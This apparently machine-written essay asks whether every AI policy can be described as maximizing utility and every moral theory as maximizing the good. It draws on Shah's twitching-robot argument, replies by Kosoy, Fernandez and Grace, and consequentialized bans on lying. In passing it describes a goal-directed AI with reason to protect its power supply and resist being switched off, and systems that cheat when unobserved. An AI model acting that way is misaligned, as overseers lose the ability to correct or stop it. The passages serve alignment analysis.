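# Can every AI policy be described as maximizing utility, and every moral theory as maximizing the good?

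## Policies, utility functions and consequentialism: the background

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists and computer scientists use such functions to describe how people, firms and machines choose. An agent that maximizes utility picks the available option whose outcome has the highest number. Similarly, consequentialism is a family of views in ethics on which an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome.

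For any rule of behaviour an AI system might follow, however pointless, there is a utility function that the rule maximizes. Many philosophers believe that, similarly, for any plausible moral theory, even one whose defenders reject consequentialism, somebody can construct a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism agrees with that theory about every act. This flexibility is a little suspicious. If every machine maximizes utility, an engineer learns nothing from hearing that a particular machine does. She doesn't learn, for example, whether it is goal-directed. Researchers dispute the exact definition of that word, but it roughly means that the machine aims at some result and would adjust its behaviour to reach it if circumstances changed.

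### A robot that turns twice

A robot starts facing north, makes a quarter turn left or right, makes another, then stops. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, here the direction it faces. Its *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, for example compass at north, left turn, compass at west. A complete history runs to the end, and this robot has four possible ones: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. It has only two possible final states, because two turns in the same direction leave it facing south and two opposite turns bring it back to north. Someone who sees only that it ends facing north can't tell which way it turned first.

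A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. The robot's policy has to cover the start, the moment after a left turn and the moment after a right turn. With two possible actions in each situation, there are eight policies but only four complete histories. Policies that produce the same history differ only in situations that never arise. Suppose one robot always turns left, while another turns left at the start and then repeats its last turn. Both turn left twice. An observer could tell them apart only by forcing both to turn right first, after which the first robot would turn left and the second would turn right.

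Two systems are *extensionally equivalent* when they act alike in every situation, including situations that never come up. So these two robots are not extensionally equivalent, even though films of them would look identical.

An outcome is whatever a utility function assigns numbers to. It could be a state, a history or a whole possible world, and the choice affects which preferences the function can represent. An agent's *menu* is the set of outcomes it can choose between in a given situation. If outcomes are complete histories, the robot's menu has four items at the start and two after its first turn. If outcomes are final states, the menu is north and south both times. A utility function on histories can rank left-left above every other history, but one on final states can't, because left-left and right-right end in the same state and must get the same number.

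### Expected utility

The robot faces no uncertainty, so maximizing utility just means ending up with the top-ranked outcome available. Most choices involve chance. The standard proposal is to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent performs A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is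 the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to measure the gaps between a person's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and raise the probability of Cardiff until she likes the ticket exactly as much as Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would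 do equally well, since the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

This method makes the strong assumption that she values a lottery at its expected utility. A lottery here is any option that yields outcomes with definite probabilities, including options that yield one outcome for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences.

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, she ranks one at least as high as the other.
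- *Transitivity*: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers C to B and B to A, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The Bangkok measurement needs this, because otherwise there might be no odds at which she is indifferent.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which she prefers. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

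The theorem is that her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. She need not know the function or calculate anything for this to hold.

The theorem leaves open what the outcomes are. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* begins by letting X be "a set of outcomes". X might contain sums of money, holidays, or complete histories that include every turn the robot makes. The four conditions restrict how an agent ranks lotteries over the members of X, but they don't limit how finely we can divide the world into outcomes.

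The term "preference" is also used loosely. Some economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that, on this reading, completeness holds automatically as long as the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may lack a judgement about some pairs of options. The first reading is easier to apply to a machine, because its choices are easy to record and it isn't obvious what its judgements would be. But on that reading a machine that has to choose meets the completeness condition by definition, so no observation of its choices could show that it violates the condition.

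### Consequentialism and its rivals

Consequentialism likewise does not specify how to rank outcomes. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham rank them by total pleasure minus total pain, while ethical egoists rank them by how good they are for the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, even a silly theory can be consequentialist, such as the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

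Rivals to consequentialism explain rightness differently. Deontologists believe in duties, such as the duty to keep promises, and in constraints, which forbid certain kinds of act even when they would do more good than harm. On one common reading, Kantians hold that an act is right when it shows proper respect for humanity. Virtue ethicists judge an act by what a person of good character would do. These theories disagree most visibly in their *verdicts*, their judgements that particular acts are right or wrong.

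In *Consequentialize This* (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown describes a typical dispute between a consequentialist and a critic. The critic brings up a doctor who murders a healthy patient for her organs. This would have the best consequences, the critic says, but it is plainly immoral, so consequentialism is false. The consequentialist replies that this depends on what makes consequences good. If violating a patient's rights makes an outcome enough worse, the murder doesn't have the best outcome after all. The critic can then become a consequentialist while still holding that the murder is wrong.

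This reply works only if the murder itself is part of the outcome. Utilitarians have tended to think of an outcome as an act's later effects, which suits them because they care only about pleasure and pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. Brown treats the outcome as an entire possible world. A broken promise is then part of the outcome, just as a left turn is part of the robot's history. I think the whole comparison depends on this point, because in both fields the flexibility comes from including the act in what is ranked.

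Philosophers use the term *consequentializing* for building a ranking of outcomes that, combined with consequentialism, gives the same verdicts as a rival theory. Two moral theories are extensionally equivalent when they give the same verdict on every act, even if they explain those verdicts differently. For example, William Paley held that an act is right because it accords with God's will, and that God, being good, wills whatever produces the most happiness. A secular utilitarian can accept all of Paley's verdicts while rejecting his theology.

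### The two claims

Put in matching form, the claims are:

- For every policy, there is a utility function that the policy maximizes.
- For every plausible moral theory, there is a ranking of outcomes whose maximization gives the theory's verdicts.

| | Policies | Moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| What the representation must match | the action after each history | the verdict on each available act |
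| What does the representing | a utility function | a ranking of outcomes |
| The usual outcome | a complete history | a whole possible world, act included |
| Scope | every policy | every *plausible* theory |
| Subject | what an agent does | what an agent ought to do |

The claim about policies is easy to establish. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which draws on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, argues that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others. The philosopher James Dreier's method for moral theories is nearly as simple. It takes whatever feature a theory counts against an act and counts it against the outcome instead.

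The moral claim is more contentious, partly because it is limited to "plausible" theories. Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others, accept it. Brown argues that no ranking can capture some familiar kinds of moral theory. A defender can answer an apparent counterexample by finding a cleverer ranking or by denying that the theory was plausible. The second reply is sometimes useful, but a defender who relies on it too often ends up with a claim that no example could refute.

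The last row of the table marks a difference that remains even when the matching succeeds. The claim about policies describes behaviour, so an engineer can test a utility function against what the robot does without asking whether the robot was right to turn left. A moral theory is about what people ought to do, and people often don't do it, so recording their behaviour won't test the theory. The structure differs too, because a policy, as defined here, selects one action, whereas a moral theory may permit several acts on the same menu and forbid the rest. A ranking that reproduces the theory's verdicts has to get the permissions right as well as the prohibitions.

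### Truth, emptiness and content

Three questions arise about the claims that every AI policy can be described as maximizing utility and every moral theory as maximizing the good. The first is whether each claim is true, the second is whether its truth would make the label meaningless, and the third is what restrictions would restore some meaning. The first two are easily confused, as when someone infers from "every policy maximizes some utility function" that "talk of goals is empty".

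This inference needs an extra premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing states explicitly for the case of ethics. If every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent, and if two theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, then there is no real difference between consequentialism and its rivals. Someone who thinks that Paley and the secular utilitarian disagree about something real will reject the second premise, and can do so while accepting the first.

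For policies, the extra premise would be that "goal-directed" means only "maximizes some utility function", which few people mean by it. A forum post, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's reasoning as follows: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. This reasoning depends on the two phrases having different meanings. "Maximizes some utility function" applies to all behaviour and so doesn't distinguish any of it, while the meaning of "goal-directed" is unaffected. The commenter accepts the logic but thinks Shah misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

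A restriction can restore content to the claim that a policy maximizes utility, as the turning robot shows. The restriction requires the utility function to depend only on the final state and to give north and south different numbers. It also requires the robot to do the best it can after every history, including those it never reaches by itself. If south ranks higher, the robot must repeat its first turn, and if north ranks higher, it must turn the opposite way. The first turn can be left or right in both cases, so four of the eight policies pass. The other four fail because they make the same second turn regardless of the first.

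The description now has *predictive force*, meaning that it rules out behaviour nobody has yet observed. If an engineer sees the robot go left-left and has reason to believe that it meets the restriction, she can predict that its second turn will be to the right if somebody forces its first turn to the right. Without the restriction, she can't make such a prediction. A utility function that ranks left-left highest is then a *trivial representation*, because she derived it from the behaviour it was supposed to explain and could have done the same whatever the robot did.

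Restrictions can be used in ethics too. Several philosophers call a theory consequentialist only if it ranks outcomes the same way whoever is choosing. Others prefer a broader usage, partly because it counts egoism as consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism treats this as largely a matter of words, provided that each writer makes clear which claims are at stake. That seems right about the label, but it is less reassuring in the robot's case, where the restriction was useful only because the engineer had some reason to believe that the robot met it.

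## A robot that twitches at random

If we allow every utility function on histories, even a machine with no purpose counts as a utility maximizer. In 2018 Rohin Shah illustrated this with a robot whose motors are driven by a random number generator, so it only twitches. It doesn't guard its power supply, and if it breaks down, it stops. Hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. But Shah's method for constructing a utility function that a machine maximizes requires only the machine's policy, so it works for this robot too.

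He was responding to an argument that highly intelligent AI would be dangerous. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), strong enough optimization removes any inconsistency in a system's choices that humans could predict. A highly intelligent AI should then look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people infer that such an AI would be dangerous, since a maximizer whose utility function is slightly wrong might do great harm. The twitching robot is a problem for that inference because it also looks like a maximizer but is harmless.

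### Scoring each twitch

Write h for the history so far and a for the next action. Shah's function is:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets a score at each step, and adding up the scores gives the utility of a complete history.

Suppose the robot twitches only twice, left or right each time. Like the turning robot's policy, its policy has to cover three situations: the start, after a left twitch, and after a right twitch. We toss a coin for each situation in advance and get left for the first and right for the other two. This policy has no purpose, but Shah's function gives it the following scores.

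| Complete history | First twitch | Second twitch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| left-right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| right-left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right-right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The policy produces left-right, which has the highest total. It also does best from the other two points. After a first twitch to the left, a second left adds nothing and a right adds 1. The same is true after a first twitch to the right, which the robot never makes by itself. If the coins had fallen differently, the table would have had different numbers, and the policy would still have had the highest total.

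Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule this out. Most of its conditions are about lotteries, and Shah points out that in a world without chance they only require the agent's preferences to be transitive. An observer who sees the robot produce one complete history can rank that history above the rest, and one choice can't make a ranking circular. Ngo adds that the theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single time, including preferences between options it will never have to choose between. The observer sees only actual choices, spread over time. If the outcomes are complete histories, no set of observed choices can violate the conditions.

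Shah credits the construction to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposes learning a reward function, which gives an AI system a number at each step, from a user's feedback and then training the system to maximize it. They used the construction more hopefully, to argue that some reward function would avoid a list of known failures, such as a system that resists being switched off or that cheats when nobody is watching. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves well. Suppose we reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. Then, they argue, a system that maximizes reward will stay in H.

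Leike and colleagues assume only that H isn't empty. Strictly, in a world with chance events, they also need some policy that can stay in H whatever happens, because bad luck might otherwise push any system out of H. They acknowledge that the proof leaves the practical work undone. Somebody still has to learn the reward function from a reasonable amount of feedback, and it has to give sensible rewards in situations that the feedback didn't cover. Anyone who already has H can write the function in one line, but getting H is the hard part. Shah's version avoids this difficulty because he starts with a policy and derives the function from it.

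### When an action ends the run

The two versions differ slightly. Shah's gives a point whenever the action matches the policy, even if the robot has deviated from it before, while the paper's gives a reward only if the whole history is in H. The difference matters when an action can end the run.

Suppose the robot can twitch up to three times, but a left twitch at the start pulls out its plug. Its policy is to twitch left at the start and, if something makes it twitch right instead, to keep twitching right. Following the policy earns 1 point and ends the run. If the robot twitches right at the start, it earns nothing for that twitch but can then match its policy twice and finish with 2 points. So the policy doesn't maximize the function meant to represent it. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming runs that never end.

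The author repairs this by giving the robot nothing from its first deviation onwards. Twitching left now earns 1, and twitching right three times earns 0. But unlike Shah's version, this function doesn't settle what the robot should do once it has twitched right, because every continuation then earns 0 and left and right are equally good. The same happens in the two-twitch example after a right twitch at the start, so two of the eight policies do equally well from every point.

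Another repair, worked out here rather than taken from Shah or the paper, is to keep giving points after a deviation but to make each step worth half as much as the one before: 1/2 for the first match, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. If a run lasts at most n steps, everything after step t is worth at most

1/2^(t+1) + … + 1/2^n = 1/2^t − 1/2^n,

which is less than the 1/2^t that the robot loses by deviating at step t. Later points can never make up for a deviation. This is true after every history, including those the policy never produces, so the prescribed action is always the only best one. The three rules treat the robot with the plug as follows.

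| Scoring rule | Left, which ends the run | Right three times | Best action after a forced right twitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every match | 1 | 2 | right |
| 1 for every match, but 0 from the first deviation on | 1 | 0 | left and right tie |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 for matches | 1/2 | 3/8 | right |

If the run can go on forever, the later steps could add up to exactly 1/2^t, which would allow a tie. Weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on prevent this, because the later steps then add up to at most half of what the robot loses.

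If an engineer forces the robot's first twitch to the right, the weighted function determines what the robot then does. But the representation is still trivial, because she has to know what the robot would do before she can write the function.

### Optimal and uniquely optimal

A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy does better after any history. It is uniquely optimal if, in addition, every other policy does worse after at least one history. If every complete history has a utility of 0, no policy does better than any other, so all eight policies in the two-twitch example are optimal. This constant function is enough to show that every policy is optimal for some utility function, but the scores for matching also show that each policy is uniquely optimal for one.

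We can't get uniqueness for a robot that really is random. In the example, we tossed the coins in advance, so the policy was a fixed rule. A robot that tosses a coin before each twitch has a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, which is how Leike and colleagues define policies.

Let V(left) and V(right) be the best expected utilities the robot can get after each twitch, and let p be its probability of twitching left. If it does as well as it can afterwards, its expected utility is

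p · V(left) + (1 − p) · V(right).

This is an average of the two values, so if they differ, the robot would do better by always making the twitch with the higher value. A random policy can therefore be optimal only if all the actions it sometimes takes have equal value. In the two-twitch example, the second coin toss requires left-left to have the same utility as left-right, and right-left the same as right-right. The first toss then requires all four to have the same utility, so the utility function must be constant.

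A utility function can rank one run of the robot highest even though the robot's policy doesn't maximize its expected value. Suppose we watch the robot go left-right, then give that history a utility of 1 and the others 0. The history we saw has the highest utility, but the robot's policy produces it only one time in four. The policy's expected utility is therefore 1/4, while a robot that always goes left-right gets 1.

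The constant function fits the policy but predicts nothing, because it fits a robot that always twitches left, or one that twitches left nine times out of ten, equally well. If the robot could also stay still but never did, a utility function could rule that out by ranking it lower, but it still wouldn't predict how often the robot twitches left. Many random number generators are ordinary programs that compute their numbers from a starting value. If we count that value as part of the robot, a robot with such a generator has a fixed policy, and Shah's construction applies to it.

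### What Shah concludes

Shah concludes only that fitting a utility function to a system doesn't show that the system is goal-directed. He still needs "goal-directed" to mean something, or he couldn't say that the twitching robot lacks a goal. He admits that he relies on an intuitive idea of goals rather than a definition. This is a weakness, but the robot is a clear enough case that a better definition probably wouldn't count it as goal-directed either.

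One might object that the robot is stupid, while the argument about AI was about intelligent systems. Shah replies that a machine could contain a very accurate model of the world and never use it when choosing what to do. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but this follows from what people want from machines, not from the theorem. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and he wants those who make arguments about AI risk to explain why this is likely.

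The twitching robot is also easy to confuse with a robot that maximizes twitching. An intelligent machine that chose its actions to twitch as many times as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to protect its power supply and to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't twitch without power. Shah agrees that this machine would be a threat. The two robots might look the same until somebody tried to switch them off, when only the maximizer would have a reason to resist.

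Shah concedes that if we know a system stores a utility function explicitly and chooses by maximizing its expected value, he would expect goal-directed behaviour most of the time. A function has to be fairly simple for a machine to store it, and he thinks simple functions are especially likely to produce such behaviour. Arithmetic supports the claim about storage. A robot that twitches n times can face 2^n − 1 situations, and an arbitrary policy needs an entry for each. That is three entries for two twitches and more than a quadrillion for fifty.

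The second part is less secure. "One point for each choice of the option labelled A" is a very short utility function. A machine that maximizes its total points over its whole future has a reason to stay switched on and keep choosing. A machine that maximizes only the points from its present choice just picks A, which is one of Shah's own examples of behaviour without a goal. So the period over which the machine maximizes matters, as well as the simplicity of the function. The author who suggested the repair also argued from complexity that a machine with effectively random behaviour would need a lookup table larger than the universe. Shah replied with the example of the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator and a motor.

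### Three replies

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts that the theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, but she doubts that Yudkowsky ever claimed it did. She reads him as arguing the converse, that any goal-directed system must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such systems. On that reading, a robot without a goal isn't a counterexample to his argument.

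This may well be a better reading of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't make the claim informative. If every fixed policy maximizes some utility function, we learn nothing from hearing that a goal-directed one does. Kosoy herself says the claim is vacuous without further constraints. She concludes from Shah that researchers need a better set of assumptions for studying goals. She also thinks the subject is too important to drop, partly because powerful goal-directed systems might be the best defence against other dangerous ones.

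Ronny Fernandez, in his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes asking whether treating a system as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test. A chess program often passes, because a person can predict its moves much faster by asking what she would do in its position if she wanted to win than by working through its code by hand.

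Fernandez compares two programs that predict what the twitching robot does. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that a made-up utility function ranks highest. The second program is longer and no more accurate. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximizer. The answer depends a little on the programming language, which can change the difference in length by at most a fixed amount.

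Shah answered that this doesn't show a system is dangerous. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The example counts against the version of the test based on what is easiest for a particular person. It is a weaker objection to the version based on program length, which doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know about computers. But to find the shortest program that predicts a system, we would already need to know a lot about what the system does, and by then we could probably check directly whether it does anything dangerous.

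In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace agrees that a system can be consistent without being goal-directed. But she thinks the question for AI risk is which behaviour is likely, and that a theorem can change those probabilities without ruling any behaviour out.

Whether it does so depends on which utility functions are likely. Suppose we give each of the four complete histories in the two-twitch example a utility drawn independently and at random from the same continuous range. By symmetry, left and right are equally likely to be best at each of the three points, and the three results are independent, so each of the eight policies has a probability of 1/8. Knowing that the robot maximizes utility then gives us no reason to think any policy more likely than another. Grace needs some reason to expect certain utility functions rather than others.

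She finds it inside the system. Her example is a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evenings only. It now pays $6 for less than it first got for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence first. But if the bot really contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, however well the invented function fits. The bot has a reason to change if it can notice the problem, and its maker has a reason to change it. Inconsistent systems may also lose to consistent ones in competition.

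Grace guesses that a system that changes under this pressure will end up as a less conflicted version of what it was. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start preferring one particular sequence of trades. Because it no longer undoes its own work, it will get more of what it was after, which makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

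This seems plausible for systems that start out with preferences about things like money, points or clicks, as Grace expects AI systems to do. But the argument depends heavily on those starting preferences. Shah's robot has a random number generator instead of preferences, so it has nothing to reconcile. Grace says the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. Any pressure on the robot would have to come from outside, for example from an owner who wanted it to do something useful. Yudkowsky similarly appealed to training in a 2026 exchange about agents that trade in circles. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

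## An absolute ban on lying, rewritten as a ranking of outcomes

Shah starts with a machine's policy and works backwards to a utility function. Moral philosophers can do much the same with a theory's verdicts, using a method from James Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993). They take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and count them as part of the act's outcome. They then have to weight these features so that the acts with the best outcomes are the ones the theory permits. Dreier left the details to others. Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* calls this weighting "delicate fine-tuning", and it causes most of the difficulties.

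An absolute ban on lying is a good test case because it seems about as far from consequentialism as a theory can get. Suppose Ana's theory has two rules: never lie, and among honest acts, do whichever produces the most welfare. The first rule has no exceptions, so she may not lie even to soldiers who ask whether she is hiding refugees.

### Adding the lie to the outcome

In 2011, Dreier defended the odd-sounding claim that a lie is a consequence of lying, though not a causal one. He compared it to practising a badminton serve. Someone might do this for its effects, such as better aim and fitness, but she might also value the practice as a part of her life. In the same way, if Ana lies, her having lied is part of how the world is, whatever happens next.

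Oldenquist's older proposal, from 1966, relied only on causal consequences. He treated a lie as the result of speaking in a certain way, and speaking as the result of intentions and bodily movements. Atwell objected that an act isn't identical to the events that make it up. Cheating in an exam may consist of writing answers on cards and then looking at them, but it isn't identical to either event or to the sequence. Dreier's version avoids this dispute.

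The next step is to decide how bad the lie is. If each lie counts as much as a loss of 100 units of welfare, the value of an outcome is

V = welfare − 100 × (number of lies).

Ana should then lie whenever lying gains more than 100 units, for example by saving enough refugees. A larger penalty only raises this threshold, whereas an absolute ban forbids lying no matter how much it gains. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, therefore has each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

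Taken literally, an infinite penalty for lying makes one lie as bad as a thousand. It also makes a one-in-a-million chance of lying as bad as a certain lie, since any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. A better way is to give each outcome two numbers, one for how many lies it contains and one for its welfare. The outcome with fewer lies ranks higher, and welfare matters only when the number of lies is equal.

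No ordinary utility function can represent this ranking of gambles. If one honest act yields 10 units of welfare and another yields 5, von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition requires some gamble between the 10 units and a lie that Ana likes exactly as much as the 5 units. But she prefers the 5 units to every such gamble, because each includes some chance of a lie. *The Asymmetry Argument* (Peterson 2008) raises this problem for absolute prohibitions in general and points to a solution from 1954, in which Hausner dropped the continuity condition and represented value by lists of numbers.

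The lists create a practical problem because Ana can rarely be certain that she is being honest, since she may be partly fooling herself. If one remark has a 0.1% chance of being a lie and another has a 0.2% chance, she must choose the first, however much good the second would do, so her second rule would almost never apply. One solution is to forbid acts that she believes, at the time, have too high a probability of being lies. She can be certain of avoiding those acts, and can choose among the rest by welfare. But someone still has to choose the threshold, because "never lie" doesn't specify one.

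### Lies told by other people

Suppose five of Ana's colleagues will each lie to a client unless she tells one lie to stop them. She should tell it according to a ranking that puts outcomes with fewer lies higher. That contradicts her theory, which forbids her to lie and doesn't require her to minimize the total number of lies. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called such rules *side constraints*. They limit what a person may do in pursuing her goals, and minimizing violations is not one of those goals.

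Making Ana's lies count for more than her colleagues' lies doesn't solve the problem. If one of Ana's lies is worse than five by her colleague Ben, then Ben should lie when that would stop Ana from lying. But the theory forbids Ben's lie too. A single scale would have to rank Ana's lies as worse than Ben's and Ben's as worse than Ana's, which is impossible. Baumann works through the equivalent case with promises.

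So each person gets a separate ranking, which compares outcomes first by how many lies that person tells. This *agent-relative ranking* gives the right result in both cases. An outcome can rank higher relative to Ana without being better *for* her. If Ana loses her job for being honest, the honest outcome is bad for her but still at the top of her ranking.

The philosopher Mark Schroeder has objected that "better relative to Ana" is a technical notion about which nobody has intuitions. Portmore answers by ranking outcomes by what the agent has most reason to prefer, which is a more familiar idea. Dreier notes that it seems fitting for parents to prefer their own children's safety to that of other people's children. In *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* (2008), Sachs applies Portmore's idea to someone who could kill one innocent person to stop five other killings.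 He suggests that this person might have more reason to prefer not killing because he would lose his sense of integrity if he killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different reason, that people are especially responsible for their own actions.

Ranking outcomes this way gives up impartiality, which is often part of consequentialism's appeal, as Emet points out in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*. A utilitarian can tell everyone to work towards the same result, but Ana and Ben now have different aims. In the case above, each should prefer that the other lies.

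A single ranking may still be possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya for approaches that do without agent-relative rankings. One simple possibility is to count a lie told to prevent other lies as worse than all the lies it prevents, whoever tells it. Then neither Ana nor Ben should lie, but everyone else should hope that Ana stays honest and her five colleagues lie, which is a strange hope if our objection is to lies.

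### Ana's own later lies

The same problem arises within one person's life. Suppose Ana knows that unless she lies today, she will give in to pressure and tell five lies next week. Her ranking favors outcomes in which she tells fewer lies, so by that ranking she should lie today. But the absolute ban forbids today's lie too.

In a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, Carl Shulman argued that no stable "Kantian utility function" over histories of the world can represent an absolute ban on lying. He granted that a utility function could put infinite weight on lying now, but a moment later the agent would need a new function that put infinite weight on lying at that later moment.

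One reply in the thread proposed a fixed utility function that gives infinite disutility to any history in which the agent ever lies. This works if Ana can count on herself to be honest later, because she can then avoid infinite disutility only by not lying today. It fails if she will lie next week whatever she does today, because the histories available to her then all get the same infinite disutility. The commenter accepted that her behaviour would be arbitrary in that case, but an absolute ban would still forbid today's lie.

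The usual answer is to make the ranking relative to time as well as to the agent. On Monday, Ana ranks outcomes first by whether she lies on Monday, and on Tuesday by whether she lies on Tuesday. This gives the right verdict every day, but the ranking has to keep changing. Schroeder's description of the consequentializing project allows for both kinds of relativity, and Baumann cites the philosopher Jennie Louise for relativity to time.

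Someone in the thread also asked why Ana should remove the weight on Monday's lies once Monday is over. She can't change Monday, so the old weight does no harm. Only weight on *later* lies can give her a reason to lie now. This suggests a different solution, a stable ranking in which each lie outweighs all later ones combined, though no one in the thread worked it out.

Suppose Ana has one chance to lie each day from Monday to Friday, and the penalties for lying are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A lie on Monday adds 16, while lies on all four remaining days add 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. On Tuesday, Monday's penalty is already fixed, and a lie adds 8, while lies on all the remaining days add 7. In a life with n such days, a lie on day t adds 2^(n−t), and all later lies together add at most 2^(n−t) − 1. So telling the truth today always ranks above lying today, even if Ana expects to lie on every later day,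 and the ranking never changes. The penalties halve each day, like the weights that kept the twitching robot to its policy.

It's hard to see any reason for choosing weights that halve with each chance to lie, except that they produce the right verdicts. Under these weights, someone who lies on the first day and never again has a worse record than someone who is honest on the first day and lies every day after that. With one chance a day for eighty years, the first lie is worse than the last by a factor with 8,790 digits. An early lie might lead to bad habits, but we could count those effects separately, and they wouldn't make every lie outweigh all the later ones. Nor does anyone care so little about the future that tomorrow matters half as much as today.

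The stable ranking also goes wrong when we bring back the second rule, about welfare. Suppose on Monday Ana can accept or decline an invitation to dinner on Tuesday, and either answer would be honest. At dinner, the host will ask what she thinks of his cooking.

| Outcome | Welfare | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goes, and lies about the food | 10 | 1 |
| Stays at home | 5 | 0 |
| Goes, and tells the truth | 0 | 0 |

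On Tuesday, once she is at the table, she must tell the truth, so the honest dinner ranks above the dishonest one. On Monday, neither going nor staying at home involves lying, so she chooses by welfare. Going is better if she expects to lie at dinner, but staying at home is better if she expects to tell the truth. The honest dinner therefore ranks above the dishonest dinner, which ranks above staying at home, which ranks above the honest dinner, and no stable ranking can satisfy all three comparisons.

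The declining penalties avoid the circle by changing one of the theory's verdicts. On that ranking, Ana must stay at home if she expects to lie, and must accept any loss of welfare to avoid a single later lie. The original theory didn't require this, though perhaps a good person would try to avoid temptation. So Shulman seems to be right about the kind of theory he described, which combines the ban with a concern for welfare, even though a stable ranking can represent the ban alone.

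A defender could divide "stays at home" into two outcomes, depending on what Ana would have said at dinner. The ranking is then no longer circular, but it ranks evenings at home by conversations that never took place. Time-relative rankings avoid that problem, but they give Ana conflicting preferences at different times. On Monday she prefers the dishonest dinner to the honest one, so she has a reason to make it harder for herself to tell the truth on Tuesday.

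### What consequentializers claim for the recipe

Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the recipe can handle any plausible moral theory. Dreier's 2011 version, the *Extensional Equivalence Thesis*, is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that assigns every act the same moral status. Portmore's version also covers "supererogatory" acts, which go beyond what duty demands. Louise concluded in 2004 that we are all now under "the consequentialist umbrella".

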